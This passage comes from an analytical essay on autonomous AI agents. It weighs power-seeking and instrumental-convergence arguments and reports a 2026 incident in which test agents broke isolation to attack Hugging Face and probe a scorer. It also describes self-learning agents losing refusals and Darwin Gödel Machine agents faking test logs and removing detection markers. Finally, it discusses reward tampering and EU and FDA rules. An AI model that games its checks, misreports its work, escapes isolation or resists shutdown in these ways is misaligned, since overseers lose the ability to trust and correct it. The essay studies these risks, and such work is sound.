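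The robot in the model is an extreme case because it has a single goal that never changes, and it never finishes. A purchasing agent that finds paper 5% cheaper and then ends its task is nothing like it. Older experimental evidence is consistent with the theorem. *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* (2023) quotes a finding by Pan and colleagues that more capable agents often achieved "higher proxy reward and lower true reward" than less capable ones. Those agents had learned from a faulty reward rather than misread an instruction, but in both cases better optimisation makes an error in the goal more harmful.

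Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also offer two remedies. The first is for the robot to leave every unmentioned attribute as it was, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. This is difficult because the robot must protect a large number of things that nobody has listed. The second is for people to regularly revise the goal to target whatever they currently care about most. This works only if the robot changes the world slowly enough for people to react and doesn't interfere when they change its goal.

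### Why different goals favour the same means

An agent might hinder such a revision without any hostility, because adopting a new goal would make it less likely to achieve the old one. Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that advanced systems would tend to protect themselves and their goals, improve themselves and acquire resources unless their designers specifically counteracted these tendencies. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that certain means are useful for many final goals in many situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His list of such means adds better technology to Omohundro's. In the warehouse, an agent that has to cut costs and an agent that has to keep the shelves full would both benefit from a larger budget, more suppliers and staying in operation.

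We can estimate which choice is more likely to lead to an agent's best outcome without knowing its goal. Suppose the agent can hand its work back to the human buyer, which leads to one outcome, or keep working, which lets it choose later among three others. Since we don't know how much the agent values any of them, we draw the four values independently from the same distribution. Each outcome is then equally likely to be the best, so the best one has a three in four chance of being among those available if the agent keeps working. With nine outcomes available that way, the chance would be nine in ten.

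The agent's later choice is essential. If continuing to work led to one of the three outcomes at random, with equal chances, the agent would be comparing one randomly drawn value with the average of three. If the values came from any symmetric distribution, such as the bell curve, each option would be better half the time.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, prove a much more general version that needs no random draw. Any four values, say 9, 5, 4 and 2, can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways, and in 18 of them the 9 can be reached only by choosing to keep working. When Turner and colleagues write that "most" reward functions favour an action, they are counting the rearrangements of a reward function in this way.

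They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They measure it by averaging the best reward an agent could obtain from a given position over many possible reward functions, leaving out the reward for the position itself. Suppose the values in the small case are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average value is then 1/2 for one outcome and 3/4 for the best of three, so the agent's power is 1/2 after it hands its work back and 3/4 if it keeps working.

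In many of these models, an agent that is switched off stays in that state permanently. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man. When a ghost catches the player, the game ends in one final state, but a player who stays alive can still reach thousands of others. For most ways of assigning rewards to those states, it is therefore best not to die at once, although most of these rewards are unrelated to the game's actual score. Turner and colleagues conclude that agents which maximise their long-run average reward would generally stop people from deactivating them, if physically possible. They conjecture, but do not prove, that such agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

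### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem is about optimal policies, the best possible ones for a given reward, in environments with a finite number of states that the agent can fully observe. Real agents follow learned policies, and Turner and colleagues accept that even superhuman ones are rarely optimal in complex environments. They expect their conclusions to carry over to learned policies but don't prove it. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar later extended the work to trained agents. Thorstad (2024) argues in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that their result also concerns keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, and doesn't establish that agents will pursue power as such.

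Thorstad's main complaint is that arguments for catastrophe fail to separate three claims: that something is useful for many goals, that many agents are likely to pursue it, and that they are likely to pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that a state can seek power without destroying all its competitors, since it may care at least a little about the people who live in them.

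Thorstad also objects to counting rearrangements. An agent that values being switched off at 9 and the other outcomes at 5, 4 and 2 will prefer to be switched off. It would prefer something else under 18 of the 24 possible arrangements of those values, but its designers did not choose the arrangement at random. Most rearrangements of a decent person's values would favour some crime, he says, yet we don't conclude that the person only narrowly avoided becoming a criminal. Turner and colleagues partly concede the point, noting that designers usually try to specify a good reward, but they think it may still be hard to find one that gives no incentive for harmful power-seeking. The disagreement is therefore about how reliably training produces the values that designers intend, which counting rearrangements cannot settle.

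Another of Thorstad's objections shows that the argument depends heavily on what counts as a separate outcome. He imagines replacing the single switched-off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless internal states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. In the small case, suppose that handing back the work led to seven such states instead of one. Seven of the ten outcomes would then follow from that choice, and by the same reasoning it would be the better choice under most reward functions. Either the danger has an easy technical fix, or a sophisticated agent would treat all the sheep-counting states as much the same, which would mean that the number of states was never a good guide to behaviour.

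One could defend the theorem by arguing that, for an agent whose goal concerns the outside world, all of Dreamland amounts to one outcome, while continuing to work can lead to outcomes that differ in ways relevant to the goal. That seems right for a purchasing agent, but it makes the theorem somewhat less general because it assumes something about what the agent values.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow grants that a superintelligent agent's desires might be a random sample from all possible desires, and asks what it would then be likely to do. In a single decision between two actions, it is equally likely to prefer either, however elaborate the decision. With more than two actions, it is somewhat more likely to choose one that leaves less to chance. In his example with three actions, the probabilities of choosing each are about 38%, 33% and 29%. Gallow also finds that the agent would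 tend to preserve its existing desires and to favour actions that allow more choices later. He finds no such bias towards the rest of Bostrom's list, including survival and resources.

His examples show why something useful may not be worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help him get what he wants, but he does not intend to spend his life trying to become one. An agent that only wants to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to stop on the way to improve its own mind. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that instrumental rationality does not even require an agent to preserve its goals.

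Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that the danger survives several of these criticisms. They reply to Gallow that he deals mostly with one-off decisions, while the worrying behaviour would come in sequences of decisions, and his results for those don't contradict the thesis. They also answer Sharadin (2024), in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, who on their reading argues that extreme amounts of power generally serve a goal no better than moderate amounts. They seem to accept this for a goal with a natural end, such as "have fun tonight". But they argue that more resources always help with an open-ended goal such as "maximise pleasure", and they think companies have strong incentives to build agents with such goals. They add that a sufficiently superior AGI might find it easy to take control, so it would give up little by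 doing so.

This last step is the weakest. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung define AGI as a system much better than people at every kind of intellectual work, which few definitions require. How much an agent would lose by taking over also depends on what it wants, as Gallow stresses, so intelligence alone does not make that loss small. An agent that cared about its suppliers' welfare would lose a lot by ruining them, even if it could do so easily.

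Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are more persuasive on whether real agents would maximise a single goal. Some researchers expect AGI to run on competing habits formed in training instead. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer that a broadly capable system will probably be able to plan, and that it can discover useful means by planning. Habits also survive training because they help, so some may amount to hoarding resources or avoiding interruption.

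LeCun denies that intelligence brings a drive for self-preservation, and Turner and colleagues cite a 2019 piece he wrote with Anthony Zador among the works that blame such fears on anthropomorphism. He is right that intelligence doesn't imply such a drive. A demand-forecasting model can become arbitrarily accurate without developing a drive to stay switched on. But the argument about subgoals doesn't assume a drive. In Russell's usual example, a machine told to fetch coffee can't do so if someone has switched it off, so staying on helps it complete the task whether or not it cares about its own existence. Russell and his collaborators have also shown that this incentive can weaken if the machine is uncertain what its user wants, because the user's decision to switch it off is then evidence of those wishes.

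Thorstad's criticism is therefore strong against the claim that AGI will probably disempower humanity, but much weaker against the milder claim that matters for limiting everyday harm. A purchasing agent could become hard to correct just by keeping a password it no longer needs, or by committing the company to long contracts before a manager can change its instructions. The theorem gives some reason to look out for such behaviour in agents that plan, although it doesn't establish how common it will be.

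### Mistakes that take effect unseen

The case for approvals is simpler, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second remedy quantifies it. Suppose the agent changes the world at a speed of at most ε, and people inspect the result and revise the goal at intervals of δ. The agent can then move the world by at most ε × δ between inspections. If that distance is small enough, the proxy and the things people want still increase together, and people can guide the agent from one improvement to the next.

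If the purchasing agent can sign five contracts a day and a manager reviews them every Friday, up to 25 contracts can take effect before anyone sees them. If the company could cope with only five bad contracts, it would have to review them daily or limit the agent to one a day. If the buyer has to approve every contract and reads each one, no contract takes effect unseen.

The calculation assumes that the agent is efficient, meaning that it takes from what people care about only when this serves its goal. Without that assumption, the agent could do arbitrary damage for a tiny gain in the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the best policy in the worst case would then be to switch the agent off immediately.

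The fixed ordering rule can also act for months between inspections, but its owner knows in advance that only the stock will change, and by how much. With the general agent, the company can count the contracts, but it can't limit the rate of effects it hasn't thought of, such as a supplier's loss of trust or a change to a shared database. A general system that only proposes actions could have equally broad effects, but a person can object before anything happens. The best reason to think that combining generality with autonomy is worse than having either alone is that the company knows less about what could go wrong and has less time to notice it.

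A company can let an agent work without approval and still reverse or limit some of its mistakes. It can cancel an order during a waiting period, restore a database from a backup, and cap what the agent spends. These measures help when someone foresaw the kind of mistake and its effect is reversible, but they can't undo the effect of an email that a supplier has already read.

### The evidence of 2026

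In July 2026, some agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, a collection of cybersecurity tasks, attacked Hugging Face, a company whose website lets developers share AI models and data. METR investigated with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Because of a mistake in the test, some of the assigned tasks had no legitimate solution. METR judged that the agents were trying mainly to find out how the test's scorer worked, and less to steal the answers.

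The incident supports the premise about approvals most directly. According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack took place from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July, a week after it ended, that its own agents had probably carried it out. The case also fits the claim that strong optimisation sacrifices whatever the goal omits, since the task included getting a good score but not protecting an outside company's security. It doesn't test Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, which is about what happens in the limit. The evidence for the premise about unsaid instructions is mixed. The task may not have mentioned Hugging Face, but OpenAI had tried to isolate the agents, so it had thought of a boundary, which then failed.

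There is also some evidence of instrumental subgoals. Ajeya Cotra, a co-author of the METR investigation, said in a podcast in September that the agents had worked hard to get better internet access because it might be generally useful, without a specific idea of how it would help them cheat. This is close to what Omohundro and Bostrom predicted, on a modest scale. Their prediction of self-preservation fits less well, because some agents gave up their own working environments to pass information to others.

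The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, found that agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of its 122 runs, or about 8%. This supports the claim that agents sometimes go beyond what people have permitted, and is evidence against the claim that they always do. If the runs were independent, the uncertainty from the small sample alone would put the underlying rate at roughly 4% to 14%. At a rate of 8%, a company that ran such an agent once a day would have an 81% chance of at least one unsanctioned action in 20 working days. This only illustrates how a small rate adds up, since the rate for buying paper might be quite different. The count alone also doesn't show whether any of the ten agents was pursuing a subgoal.

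The roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face don't provide a comparable rate because they were exchanging messages. One agent's plan could influence hundreds of others, so it makes more sense to treat the attack as a single incident.

On one view, these cases show machines pursuing assigned goals without proper limits, rather than goals of their own. METR's account of the Hugging Face attack fits this view well. OpenAI had given the agents a test that included some impossible tasks, and the agents targeted the scorer. They used the extra internet access for the same purpose, and an agent with a strong drive to survive would be unlikely to have given up its own environment. Thorstad's distinction between pursuing a means and pursuing it to the point of catastrophe also applies, because nothing in the incident required a plan to disempower humanity.

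This is the simpler reading, though it rests partly on what the agents wrote about their reasons. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung warn that a model's written reasoning may not accurately represent its internal computations. The reading also offers limited reassurance, because an agent with no goals of its own can still break into another company's computers to pass a test.

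## Does learning after release undo safety testing?

The fourth purchasing system in the paper company's warehouse is the general agent that keeps learning after release, through monthly updates that reward it for saving money. Suppose the company tests it thoroughly in January and then releases it. By December it has had eleven updates, and a manager asks whether the January results still apply.

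The argument that safety test results don't stay valid after release starts from the fact that they describe a system as it was when tested. After release, the system changes as it learns from experience that its developers did not choose. Because the reward is only a proxy for what people want, those changes tend to raise the reward whether or not the system's work improves. The test results therefore become less reliable evidence about the system over time. A program that only ranks videos can also drift away from the version its engineers tested, but a general agent has more ways to raise its reward.

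### How the evidence expires

Suppose the January test puts the agent through 300 simulated negotiations in which a lie about a rival offer would win a discount, and it never lies. If its true rate of lying were 1%, the chance of 300 honest results would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The company can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%, at least for the January parameters and for negotiations like the simulated ones. Test results for a frozen agent can also become outdated, for example if suppliers start writing a different kind of email, but the agent is still the one the company tested. With version 4, both the suppliers and the agent change.

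People selected the data that the agent learned from before January, and could leave out bad examples. Its later data depends on which suppliers reply and on what the agent wrote to them. Outsiders can also influence that data deliberately. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot (since patched) that let a specially written email trigger a leak of sensitive data without any action by the user. That attack did not depend on learning, but if an agent also learns from its mail, a hostile message could keep affecting its behaviour after someone has deleted the message.

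These changes push the agent toward whatever raises the proxy. Suppose the software calculates savings as the list price minus the price paid, so buying a box of paper listed at $40 for $38 counts as $2 saved. The agent can increase this figure by haggling, which is what the company wants, or by lying about a rival offer. It can also change the list price in the database to $50, so that the same purchase counts as $12 saved even though the company pays no less. If the agent does this even once, perhaps while tidying the database, the next update will make it more likely to do it again. Researchers call it reward gaming or reward hacking when an agent raises its reward without achieving what the reward was supposed to measure.

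A small risk from each update adds up over many updates. If each update had an independent 1% chance of breaking a property that the company tested, such as honesty in negotiations, the property's chance of surviving 100 updates would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. An agent updated daily would reach 100 updates in just over three months, while one updated monthly would take more than eight years and would still have an 89% chance of keeping the property after the first year.

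The 1% is an illustration, and the updates are probably not independent, because they all use the same reward. If lying earns more reward, every update pushes towards it; otherwise, perhaps none does. Suppose the risk per update is equally likely to be 2% or zero, depending on whether lying earns more reward. The average risk at the first update is again 1%, but the probability of surviving 100 updates is now about 57%. Small shifts can also accumulate until a late update breaks something the first could not have, and an update can repair earlier damage.

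An outdated safety test doesn't show that an agent has become harmful. The December agent could be more honest than the January agent, but the company would have to test it again to find out. The argument becomes more worrying if learning tends to make agents less safe, and researchers have started to measure whether it does.

### Agents that learned from harmless work

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, studied agents that change their model's weights, their memory, their tools, or their workflow (the program that determines how the agent combines calls to the model). Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, studied agents that change only their memory. The weights stayed frozen in every experiment in the table.

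| Experiment | What changed | What the researchers measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues, coding agent | Memory | Refusals of harmful coding requests | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Shao and colleagues, coding workflow | Workflow | Refusals of harmful coding requests | 36.3% | 5.6% |
| Zhao and colleagues, GPT-4o in a web browser | Memory | Harmful requests carried out | 37% | 50% |
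| Zhao and colleagues, Claude 4.5 Sonnet in a web browser | Memory | Harmful requests carried out | 17% | 23% |
| Zhao and colleagues, GPT-4o in a simulated household | Memory | Harmful requests carried out | 21.2% | 29.0% |

The agents in the memory experiments had learned only from harmless tasks. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, agents browsed websites or did household chores, saved notes on how they had done it, and retrieved the three most relevant notes at each step of later tasks. All seven models became 2 to 14 percentage points more likely to carry out harmful requests on each of the three test sets.

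Longer inputs can make a model less reliable, so Zhao and colleagues replaced the notes with extra instructions of the same length. GPT-4o then carried out 38% of the harmful browser requests, compared with 37% initially and 51% when it could build up notes as it worked. The increase to 51% was therefore due to the content of the notes. Most of them were instructions for completing tasks, and they contained almost nothing about when to refuse.

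Some of the models' original safe results came from incompetence. Zhao and colleagues read through the cases that had turned from safe to unsafe and found that in some, the notes had mainly helped the model format its output correctly, so it could now finish a task it had previously failed. These made up 5% of GPT-4o's cases in the browser and 39% of Claude's in the household. If an agent passes a safety test because it is incompetent, the result will no longer hold once the agent improves, even if its willingness to do harm never changes.

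The harm in the workflow experiment was similarly unintended. Shao and colleagues used a program to improve a coding workflow over 20 rounds, judging the workflow only by how well it coded. The winning workflow wrote three answers and kept the best one. When asked for malicious software, it tended to keep the most detailed answer, which was often the most harmful.

Shao and colleagues studied changes to the weights by comparing models before and after self-training, in which a model learns from tasks that it or its software generates. Every model they tested became less safe, even where the generated data contained nothing explicitly harmful. Safety declined gradually when they measured it every 10 steps over 200 steps of training. Additional safety training raised one model's rate of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, which was still below its original level. Several of the models were base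 models, which have had little or no safety training to lose. A computer-use agent from the same study is stronger evidence, because it stopped refusing harmful instructions and avoiding phishing sites after self-training.

Memory can cause a much more sudden change. In a simulated customer-service job of 100 rounds, Shao and colleagues gave an agent 10 test questions after every 10 rounds. Its safety was stable until round 60 and then collapsed, so a test at round 50 would have given no warning. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund shortly before the collapse, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds earn high ratings. This is one run with very few questions, but it is the clearest example of the proxy problem among these experiments.

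The results for tools are less useful for judging whether safety tests go out of date as agents learn. When agents wrote a tool for one task and reused it in a riskier one, they acted unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. This shows that they write careless code, but not that they became more careless over time.

Most of these experiments measured only whether an agent refuses to help with misuse, which is one of several properties a company might test. The models are also old by late-2026 standards, and newer ones may hold up better. Even so, the studies support the claim that experience that nobody chose to be harmful can undo a tested property, and they show that freezing the weights does not prevent this. The simple remedies they tried helped only partly. Shao and colleagues told the coding agent to treat its memories as references, not rules, which brought its refusal rate back up from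 54.4% to 66.9%. Zhao and colleagues added memories of refusing harmful tasks, which made the agent safer but led it to complete fewer harmless tasks.

### A coding agent that rewrites its own code

A learning agent can also change the software around its model. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites any part of itself once it has proved that the change is an improvement. If such proofs were available, safety evidence might not go out of date, because each new version could come with its own proof. In practice nobody can prove that, for example, giving a coding agent another search tool will make it better, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test.

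The system starts with one simple coding agent, built around a frozen language model, and keeps an archive of its descendants. In each round it picks an agent from the archive, favoring those that score well and have few descendants. That agent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its own code. The system tests the copy on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code. Weak agents stay in the archive because a change that lowers the score may make a later improvement possible.

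After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks in SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, compared with 20.0% for the original. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The weights never changed, but the agents had, for example, given themselves more precise editing tools and learned to make several attempts and choose between them. These improvements were fairly general. When Zhang and colleagues ran the agents with a different model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original scored 19.0% and the best scored 59.5%.

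The agents also gamed their checks, according to *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an account on the website of the developers, Sakana AI. Some claimed to have tested their code when they had not, and wrote fake logs in which the tests passed. Because the logs became part of the agent's input, it later treated them as evidence that the code worked. The researchers then added a score for reducing this behaviour, which relied on special markers in the agent's output to detect fake tool use. Some of the new agents dealt with the problem properly, but others removed the markers against their instructions, and one got a perfect score that way.

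The researchers noticed the cheating because the archive records every change to the code. They say they found no evidence of malicious behaviour. Cheating can occur without malice, since a search for higher scores will keep any change that raises the score. Here the system's changes disabled the test itself, so a company that relied on the perfect score would have wrongly believed that its evidence was up to date.

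Zhang and colleagues left the rules for choosing agents and maintaining the archive outside the system's control. Some later designs have fewer fixed parts. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents and Gödel Agent can also edit the procedure by which they modify themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a task, so by the time it finishes it may no longer match the version that was tested.

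### An agent that investigates its reward

As far as anyone knows, the agents that removed the markers had not worked out a plan to control their own scoring. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that a sufficiently advanced agent would make such a plan. The agent they analyse is idealised, as is AIXI, the reward-maximiser that Hutter invented.

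Cohen explained the reasoning with a thought experiment in the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. A magic box displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera films the display, and a computer passes the number to the agent as its reward. The box is never wrong, so the designers have solved the problem of measuring what they want. But everything the agent has seen is consistent with both the hypothesis that its reward is the number on the box and the hypothesis that its reward is the number the camera records.

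The agent can find out by holding a piece of paper in front of the camera. If the box shows 0.6 and 0.9 is written on the paper, the agent gets a reward of 0.9. That refutes the hypothesis about the box, and an agent that maximises reward should now try to control what the camera sees. No observation could refute the hypothesis about the camera in the same way, because the number always reaches the agent through the camera. In the warehouse, the company's real savings correspond to the box, and the figure in the database corresponds to the camera. Changing a list price to $50 corresponds to holding up the paper.

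In the interview, Cohen names five assumptions behind the argument:

1. The agent can form hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person can.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and will seek information that is worth its cost.
3. It does not begin with an overwhelming bias towards the hypothesis that its designers had in mind.
4. It can test the hypotheses cheaply.
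5. It can get lasting control over its reward, even if people try to prevent this.

Cohen thinks that an agent of this kind would do better in the long run by making sure that nobody could ever interfere, because people would notice a small trick and switch it off. When the interviewer suggested that it might just seal itself in with its camera, Cohen asked what would happen if a comet came. An agent that cares only about expected reward still gains by raising its chance of the maximum from 99.9999% to 99.99999%, however much that harms everyone else. According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, Cohen and his co-authors conclude that such an agent would outcompete people for energy and leave none for growing food.

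Each assumption can fail. Cohen says the third probably fails for a chess program, because "I get a reward when I win" is a very simple hypothesis, while the alternative involves a planet, a computer and people who could be influenced by moving pawns. A rational agent would not waste moves investigating the alternative. The purchasing agent, however, already has to understand databases and the people who use them, so the alternative is barely more complicated for it. This is a good reason to think that generality makes reward gaming more dangerous.

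Cohen has also designed an agent that violates the second assumption, and he thinks it could be safe for that reason, but he expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that satisfy the assumption. Another possible remedy is to make the agent myopic, so that it cares only about the near future and has little to gain from lasting control. However, a myopic agent would be less useful for the long tasks that make autonomous agents attractive.

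One of the interviewers wondered whether people could teach the agent the difference by tampering with the camera themselves and marking those rewards as false, for example by pressing a button. Cohen replied that the agent could then hypothesize that its reward is what the camera sees as long as nobody presses the button, which fits the evidence just as well. He allowed that enough such complications might make the tampering hypothesis so elaborate that the agent would ignore it, and said he would like people to investigate this.

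Hear This Idea also raises the more basic objection that agents trained with rewards may not aim at reward at all. Training strengthens whatever behaviour came before a reward. The purchasing agent might develop a habit of hard bargaining without aiming at the database figure, much as a person can learn good manners from praise without wanting praise above everything else. Cohen replies that a habit is enough for some narrow tasks, but that an agent which has to handle new situations must work out what earns reward in each. This doesn't seem to follow. A general agent does need to work out what its current task requires, but it could do this from the user's instructions without ever considering how its developers calculate the reward.

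The extreme conclusion also depends heavily on the fifth assumption, since no current agent could keep control of its reward against everyone who wanted to stop it. Still, the argument shows another way safety evidence could become outdated. If an agent leaves its reward alone only because people would catch it tampering, it will pass every test until it is capable enough to get away with it. An agent that keeps learning might reach that point after its developers have stopped checking. The more immediate and much simpler danger for version 4 is that training can reinforce false claims and edited prices even if the agent has no theory about where its reward comes from.

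### Whether a learner can correct itself

Silver and Sutton think continual learning can also make agents safer. A fixed system may keep doing something harmful because it can't learn from experience. A learning agent could notice that its behaviour upsets people and stop. If an email template offends suppliers, version 3 will keep using it until someone intervenes, while version 4 might learn from the angry replies.

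Silver and Sutton add that people can correct the reward as well as the agent. Their example is the thought experiment about a machine that turns the whole Earth into paperclips because its goal is to make as many as possible. Their design adjusts the reward according to users' feedback, so signs of human concern would change the goal long before the machine used up the Earth. People likewise change the goals they set for one another when they see someone gaming a target. Silver and Sutton admit that this doesn't guarantee perfect alignment with what people want, and that agents which act alone for long periods leave fewer opportunities to intervene. But they also expect the physical world to slow agents down, because an agent that designs drugs, for example, still has to wait for trial results.

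The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes accepts that powerful agents of this kind may be coming, but argued in a 2025 reply that the proposal to correct an agent's reward using feedback from users leaves the central problem unsolved. User feedback is also a proxy. An agent rewarded when people say they are satisfied can earn that reward by satisfying them, but also by flattering, deceiving or manipulating them. If signs of concern lead people to change the reward, a capable agent that is doing well under the old reward has a motive to hide whatever would cause concern. The correction therefore works best on an agent too weak or short-sighted to anticipate it.

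The experiments partly support both sides. The customer-service agent learned from user satisfaction, the kind of signal Silver and Sutton want to use, and began giving away refunds. That supports Byrnes's first point, although the agent's feedback was only a rating and Silver and Sutton propose combining many signals. The Darwin Gödel Machine supports Silver and Sutton's view that people can spot gaming and respond to it. But when the researchers responded with a new score, some agents gamed that too, and the researchers caught them by reading the changes to the code. Monthly updates to billions of weights leave no comparable record a manager could read.

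Of their points, the limit that the physical world puts on learning speed is the least relevant to the purchasing agent. It limits how fast an agent can discover new drugs, but an agent that writes emails gets feedback within hours. The coding agent that stopped refusing almost half of all harmful requests had been through only three rounds of learning.

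## How safeguards change when the system has no fixed task

Ordinary product safety depends on a product's intended purpose. The maker states the purpose, engineers test the product for it, someone with authority approves the tested version, and a person can step in when the product goes wrong. That purpose determines which tests are relevant, what the approval covers and what counts as going wrong. A general agent can also have a stated purpose, but it is little help in predicting what the agent will do.

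The paper company's four purchasing systems lose these safeguards by degrees.

| Version | Intended purpose | Tests | Approval | A person who can step in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Forecaster | Predict demand | Cover the task | Holds while the model stays fixed | A buyer places every order |
| 2. Forecaster with ordering rule | Keep items in stock | Cover the task, including false stock counts | Holds until an engineer changes the rule | A manager can correct orders afterwards, and knows the worst case |
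| 3. General agent | Purchasing, by almost any means | Cover a sample of the means | Holds for the model and harness, but not for every new use | Works if someone notices in time |
| 4. General agent that keeps learning | As in version 3 | Cover a sample, for one month's parameters | Lapses at the first update, unless it covers updates | As in version 3, but the fault may also be in the new parameters |

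The tests are inadequate for version 3 because nobody can name the worst result of an output such as an email, not because there are too many possible situations. A chess program also meets positions that no tester has seen, but it can only make legal moves, so the worst result is a lost game.

Some safeguards work whatever the task is. If the company's bank blocks payments above $5,000, the block applies both to an overpriced paper contract and to a purchase nobody imagined. The company could also replace the agent's email and code tools with a single order form for paper. All four safeguards would then work roughly as they do for version 2, but the company would lose most of what it wanted a general agent for.

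### Intended purpose in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, writes much of this pattern into law. It defines an AI system as one that operates with some degree of autonomy and "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". Because of the word "may", a frozen forecaster also counts, even though it doesn't learn after release. An ordering formula on its own probably doesn't count, because the Act's introductory notes (recitals) exclude systems that only follow rules written by people.

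The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose and general-purpose models according to their capabilities (European Parliament Research, *AI Act*, 2025).

On the first track, a system is high-risk mainly because of its use. Annex I covers AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, toys and lifts. Annex III lists uses in areas such as recruitment, credit, education and policing. The provider (whoever develops the system and puts it on the market) must manage its risks, test it, document it and design it so that people can oversee and stop it. The system must also pass a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements that the provider can often carry out itself. The system's intended purpose is whatever the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documents.

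Buying paper is not on either list, so all four purchasing systems start outside the high-risk rules. But suppose version 3 finds that slow packing causes expensive rush orders, and starts assigning warehouse staff to tasks by how fast each worked last month. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists task allocation among the high-risk employment uses. A program sold for that job would have been high-risk from the start, but here nobody intended the use. Under the Act, a customer who changes the purpose of a general-purpose system and so makes it high-risk takes on the provider's duties. It is less clear what follows when the agent picks the new use to lower costs and its owner learns of it a month later. The duty to plan for foreseeable misuse doesn't resolve this, because it is one of the high-risk rules and would apply only after someone had classified the agent as high-risk.

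The duties on the second track apply whatever the model's purpose. Under the Act, a general-purpose model is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Its provider must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most capable models, those with "systemic risk", must also evaluate them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies these duties to models the company has released and, in some cases, to models it uses internally, where the risk is that a model gets around oversight.

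This part of the Act best fits a system without a fixed task, but it applies to the company that trained the model, not to the paper company, which chose the tools, wrote the instruction and set the reward for the monthly updates. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used for the original training. Training on a few months of purchasing emails would take far less.

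Much of the high-risk track is not in force yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed it in July 2026. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the current dates.

| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on practices such as social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to fine those providers; the duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system |
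| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses listed in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in the products listed in Annex I |

The Omnibus also took AI in machinery out of the direct scope of the high-risk rules, according to Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026). This could affect the paper company if it bought a robot to fetch the boxes.

### Changes approved in advance

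A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, changes to a learning system don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance, at the first assessment, and described them in the technical documentation. Without this exception, a learning system would need a new assessment after every update, which would make it unsellable. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page describes the permitted kind of learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", and treats a system whose intended purpose changes as a new system. The rule therefore assumes that the functions stay the same while the system gets better at them.

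It is also unclear how the Act applies to learners released before the dates in the table. According to the Legal 500, a high-risk system already on the market falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly after the relevant date, and it is hard to say whether a year of learning counts as a change of design. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), published by CERRE, a research centre on regulation, is about the related problem of substantial modification.

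The United States has a similar rule for medical devices, with more detail about what an acceptable plan contains. A manufacturer that significantly changes a device must normally make a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A law of December 2022 lets the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. In guidance finalised two years later, the FDA asks manufacturers to describe the specific changes they plan and to assess the benefits and risks of those changes, alone and in combination. It also asks for a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing each update, including the results that the update must achieve.

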